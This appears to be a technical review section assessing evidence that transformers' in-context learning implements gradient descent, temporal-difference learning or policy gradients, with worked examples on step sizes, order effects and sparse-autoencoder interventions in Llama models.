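In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the regression studies show only that weights implementing gradient descent exist, or that training on regression prompts finds them. Neither result shows what a model learns from ordinary text. This objection still stands, and only experiments on pretrained models can answer it.

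They also doubt that a real model could contain the weights von Oswald and colleagues constructed, partly because of the step size. The constructed output matrix contains $\eta/N$, which changes with the number of examples $N$ and becomes infinite when there are none. But a trained layer stores a fixed number, which produces no update when there are no examples. This objection rules out a plain-sum layer that keeps the same step size at every prompt length, but it does not rule out gradient steps in general.

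Another reason is that more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices are zero, while the matrices of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, have far fewer entries near zero. But changing the basis of the keys, the queries and the residual stream would remove these zeros without changing what the model computes, so LLaMA-7B could still run the same algorithm with different matrices.

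Their argument from example order is stronger. Gradient descent on the whole set of examples averages the gradients, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. Language models' answers do depend on order, so in-context learning can't be exactly equivalent to this kind of gradient descent. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that Dai and colleagues used the examples one at a time, which makes the result depend on order.

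This reply addresses the theoretical argument but does not explain the measurements. Shen and colleagues presented eight news-classification examples to LLaMA-7B in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across orders with in-context learning than after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

However, the effect of order depends on the step size. Take two conflicting examples, $(1,2)$ and $(1,4)$, and update $w$ from zero on one example at a time:

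| Step size | $w$ if $(1,2)$ comes first | $w$ if $(1,4)$ comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The difference between the two orders is $2\eta^2$, so it is 25 times as large for the larger step. To rule out sequential gradient descent, we would have to compare order effects over a range of step sizes, including the one that best fits the model's answers. Position encodings and the causal mask could also make a model sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to the step size.

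Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely output tokens. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples for 200 passes, with four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005. In-context learning shared fewer top tokens with the fine-tuned models than with another in-context run that had the examples in a different order. But two fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training times usually shared few tokens too. The low overlap is evidence that these particular fine-tuning runs don't match in-context learning, but it doesn't rule out a match at another step size.

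They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, in case the implicit model is stored there. Testing every subset of the weights would have taken too much computation, so an untested subset may match better.

### Objections about metrics and baselines

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured similarity. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before computing how much it had changed. Suppose the output without examples is $z$, and the two methods add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both new outputs then have length $2\lVert z\rVert$, and the changes after scaling are

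$$\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 0.25 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. Removing the scaling lowered the average similarity for the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn in context. Over five tasks, the changes in attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.086 in the trained model and 0.088 in an untrained one, so this similarity can't be evidence that the model learned a learning algorithm in pretraining. For changes in attention scores, the similarity was higher in the trained model (0.22 against 0.15), although not on every task.

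A further objection is that a layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas backpropagation also uses later layers to compute a layer's gradient. Deutch and colleagues therefore tested a version of fine-tuning in which each layer has its own loss, based on the next-word prediction read from that layer. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores.

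The larger similarity may be partly due to step size. The new method produced larger gradients, but Deutch and colleagues kept the original learning rates, so its updates were also larger. They mention this as a possible cause and suggest searching over learning rates in future work. We also can't tell how much of the improvement depends on pretraining, because the untrained models used ordinary fine-tuning.

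Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" means different things in these studies. Von Oswald and colleagues take the gradient of a small linear model that the transformer fits to the prompt, while Dai and colleagues take the gradient of the transformer's own weights. A fine-tuning learning rate of 0.003 therefore can't be compared with the step size of 0.476 derived for regression prompts.

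### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD learning in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared it with Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\delta=R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\delta.$$

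This model's residual stream has 8,192 coordinates, and a single coordinate usually mixes several kinds of information. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct the residual stream from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a separate autoencoder for each task and each of the model's 80 blocks, then looked for features that correlated with the TD error.

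In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, with no reward for this step, and then chose again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes. Its rewards were well above chance, while those of an 8-billion-parameter version were roughly at chance.

Q-learning described the choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (lower is better). With two choices per episode, there were at most 6,000 choices, so Q-learning typically gave the chosen action a probability of at most 63%, compared with at most 62% for the immediate-reward model. Q-learning therefore leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

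In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 simulated Q-learning agents as they learned to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt contained the agents' earlier moves and rewards. Llama predicted the same moves less well when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it wasn't just continuing the pattern of moves.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words, arranged in three groups of five with few connections between the groups, and predicted the next word. TD learning still applies because it can also learn the successor representation, which estimates how often each state will follow another, with later visits discounted. Features in Llama correlated more strongly with the successor representation (maximum correlation 0.62) than with a table of observed transitions (0.49).

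The researchers tested whether the TD features matter by setting them to zero and putting the reconstructed activations back into the model:

| Task | Correlation of the chosen features with the TD error | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 0.58 | One feature in block 34 set to zero | Lower rewards, choices less like Q-learning |
| Predicting moves in the grid | At least 0.75 | Four features in different blocks set to zero | Worse predictions |
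| Predicting the next word | 0.60 | One feature in block 64 set to zero | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%; the highest possible was 25% |

In the first two tasks, Demircan and colleagues also removed the features least correlated with the TD error, which had little effect. Forcing the TD feature in the first task to $-10$ weakened the later features that normally track values and TD errors. These experiments are good evidence that Llama uses the information in the TD features, but they don't establish how it computes the errors, which is left to future work. The autoencoders are also specific to each task, so we don't know whether the same features are active in all three.

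### The learning rate in the Llama study

Demircan and colleagues set the learning rate of their Q-learning model to 0.1 in the first two tasks and 0.05 in the third, with a discount factor of 0.99. They don't describe how they chose these values, so we can't treat them as measurements of Llama's learning rate. In the grid task, 0.1 is the learning rate of the simulated agents whose moves Llama predicted.

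The values aren't directly comparable across tasks either. In the first task, the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four transitions because this matched Llama's behaviour and activations well. In the other two, they averaged it over the whole history. If the value update also uses this average, the newest transition has a weight of $0.1/4=0.025$ in the first task but only $0.1/320\approx0.0003$ after 320 transitions in the grid.

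Fitting a learning rate to choices is also difficult because the choices depend on both the learning rate and how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. Suppose two actions start with a value of zero, the agent takes one and receives 6 points, and a logistic function turns the difference in value into the probability of choosing that action again. A learning rate of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 1 gives a probability of 65%, and so does a learning rate of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 0.5. After a second reward of 6 points for the same action, the probabilities are 76% and 75%, so it would take many choices to tell the two agents apart.

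The activations could provide a better estimate of the learning rate. If an action leads straight to a reward and that reward changes, each visit multiplies the TD error by $1-\alpha$. An initial error of 1 falls to 0.9 and then 0.81 for $\alpha=0.1$, but to 0.5 and then 0.25 for $\alpha=0.5$. If a feature is proportional to the TD error, subtracting the ratio of its successive values from 1 gives the learning rate, whatever the feature's scale.

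Such a measurement would still not locate the source of the learning rate. None of the features in the study was shown to set the step size, because the experiments only removed or fixed features that track the error. We can see the difference by changing either quantity for an agent with a current value of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Change | New value after an error of 2 | New value after an error of −1 |
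|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Error set to zero | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate set to zero | 5 | 5 |
| 2 added to the error | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Learning rate doubled | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Setting either the learning rate or the error to zero stops the update, so that intervention can't distinguish them. Adding a positive constant to the error has the same effect as doubling the learning rate when the error is positive, but the opposite effect when it is negative. Increasing a feature that sets the step size should therefore make both positive and negative updates larger in magnitude, and the feature's value shouldn't depend on the sign of the error.

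The network may not have a separate feature for the learning rate. If the weights that read the TD error always multiply it by the same number, the learning rate is in those weights. As in linear attention, the value read from those weights would also depend on the scale of the TD-error feature.

### Context as a change to the feed-forward weights

The weight change with which Dherin and colleagues replace the context has an explicit formula. If $W$ is the first weight matrix after attention, and attention outputs $a$ for the query alone and $a+d$ when the context is present, then $W$ becomes

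$$W+\frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This is the smallest change that works, and it doesn't alter how $W$ acts on directions orthogonal to $a$. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs computed in these two ways agreed to about one part in a million.

The formal learning rate in this description, $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$, doesn't measure how much the model learns from the context. Suppose all quantities are single numbers, $W=1$, and the context changes the attention output from 2 to 3. The weight change is 0.5 and the formal learning rate is 1/4. If the context changes the output from 4 to 6 instead, the weight change is still 0.5, but the formal learning rate falls to 1/16.

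Dherin and colleagues also construct a linear attention layer whose weight change is an actual gradient step on the squared error. The keys are $-\eta x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. On the prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $x=3$, $\eta=0.05$ gives a prediction of 1.5. Their loss is a sum over the examples, so $\eta=0.05$ corresponds to a step size of 0.1 for the averaged loss. The formal learning rate is $1/3^2\approx0.11$. Doubling the keys doubles the prediction but doesn't change the formal learning rate, which depends only on the query.

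To connect the description to learning in a trained model, one experiment compared the implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same regression examples. Both kinds of change reduced the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implicit changes are relevant to the task, but the measure of alignment ignores the size of the changes, so the experiment doesn't give a step size.

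The implicit weight change also depends on the query, so a single prompt doesn't produce a single updated model. In a one-layer transformer, one weight change fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked fairly well for new queries. We could compare such a shared change with the gradient of a specified loss, though for a language model we would first have to decide which loss to use. If the change and the gradient had the same direction on many prompts, the ratio of their sizes would be a task-relevant step size.

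### Scored answers and policy gradients

For prompts with scored answers, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* constructs a linear attention layer that changes the query's hidden state $h$ to

$$h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the vector for answer $i$ and $r_i$ is its score. The score path reads the scores, the value path copies the answers, and the output matrix contains $\eta/N$. The query's own score slot contains a constant, and doubling this constant has the same effect as doubling $\eta$, so the step size again depends on a product.

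The update equals a step of REINFORCE only if the scores average zero and the matrix that turns hidden states into output probabilities is the identity. But the experiments used raw scores. For scores of 61 and 78, subtracting the average gives $-8.5$ and $8.5$, so REINFORCE makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. With the raw scores, the layer moves the hidden state towards both answers.

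The researchers tested the idea on five open-weight models, using them to improve prompts and to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training. For eight scored answers, the rank correlation between an answer's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.44 and 0.74. It dropped to about zero when they shuffled the scores, so the models respond to the scores themselves.

They also found that the change in each answer's log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of answers grew from 2 to 32. They interpret this as the predicted $\eta/N$, but fixed weights can't contain a factor that changes with $N$. The averaging in softmax attention is a simpler explanation, and it would give each answer a smaller share even if the model took no gradient step.

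The score format is also a problem for a fixed $\eta$. In the linear construction, writing a score as 82 instead of 0.82 makes the update 100 times larger. But the models improved by similar amounts with both formats over ten rounds, 0.18 with percentages and 0.19 with decimals. They probably adjust for the scale of the scores, so a step size defined for the printed numbers wouldn't describe the models.

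The experiment closest to a step-size intervention scaled the output of the score-tracking attention heads mentioned earlier. Multiplying the output by 1.5 raised the rank correlation between scores and log-probability changes by 15–23%, and multiplying it by 0.5 lowered the correlation by 31–42%. Scaling random heads in the same way changed the correlation by less than 5%. But if the score-tracking heads only set the size of a gradient step, scaling them should make the log-probability changes larger or smaller and leave their ranking almost the same. The study doesn't report the sizes of these changes after the intervention, so it doesn't show whether the step size changed by the expected factor.

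A direct comparison with REINFORCE has the same limitation. After one fine-tuning step on the same eight answers, the log-probability changes had an average cosine similarity to the in-context changes of 0.44, 0.55 and 0.53 for learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. The similarity is nearly the same for the two larger learning rates, although they differ by a factor of 10.

### Recurrent agents that adapt their learning rate

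In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks, then kept the weights fixed. The networks continued to learn within each new task through their changing activations. Their choices corresponded to a higher learning rate when reward probabilities changed often than when the probabilities were stable. A single learning rate stored in the weights can't explain this difference, so the apparent learning rate must depend on the network's activations.

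In an LSTM, the kind of network they used, the gates are a natural place to look for the learning rate. A memory cell updates its content $c$ to $fc+ig$, where $g$ is new information and the gates $f$ and $i$ are activations between 0 and 1. If $c$ is an estimated reward, $g$ is the latest reward, and $f=1-i$, then $i$ is the learning rate. With an estimate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, a gate of 0.1 gives a new estimate of 0.55, and a gate of 0.3 gives 0.65. But a trained network may spread the estimate over many cells, so a single gate may not determine the size of the whole update. A unit whose activity tracks how fast the task changes may set the learning rate, but confirming this requires showing that an intervention on the unit changes the size of later updates.

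An agent can also appear to change its learning rate without having one. Suppose an action gives a reward with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent starts by treating both as equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to infer which is correct. Three rewards in a row raise its predicted chance of reward from 0.5 to 0.68, then 0.765, then 0.791. Fitting a learning rate to each change gives 0.36, 0.26 and 0.11. The updates shrink because the agent assigns more and more probability to 0.8, and it doesn't need to store or compute the fitted rates.
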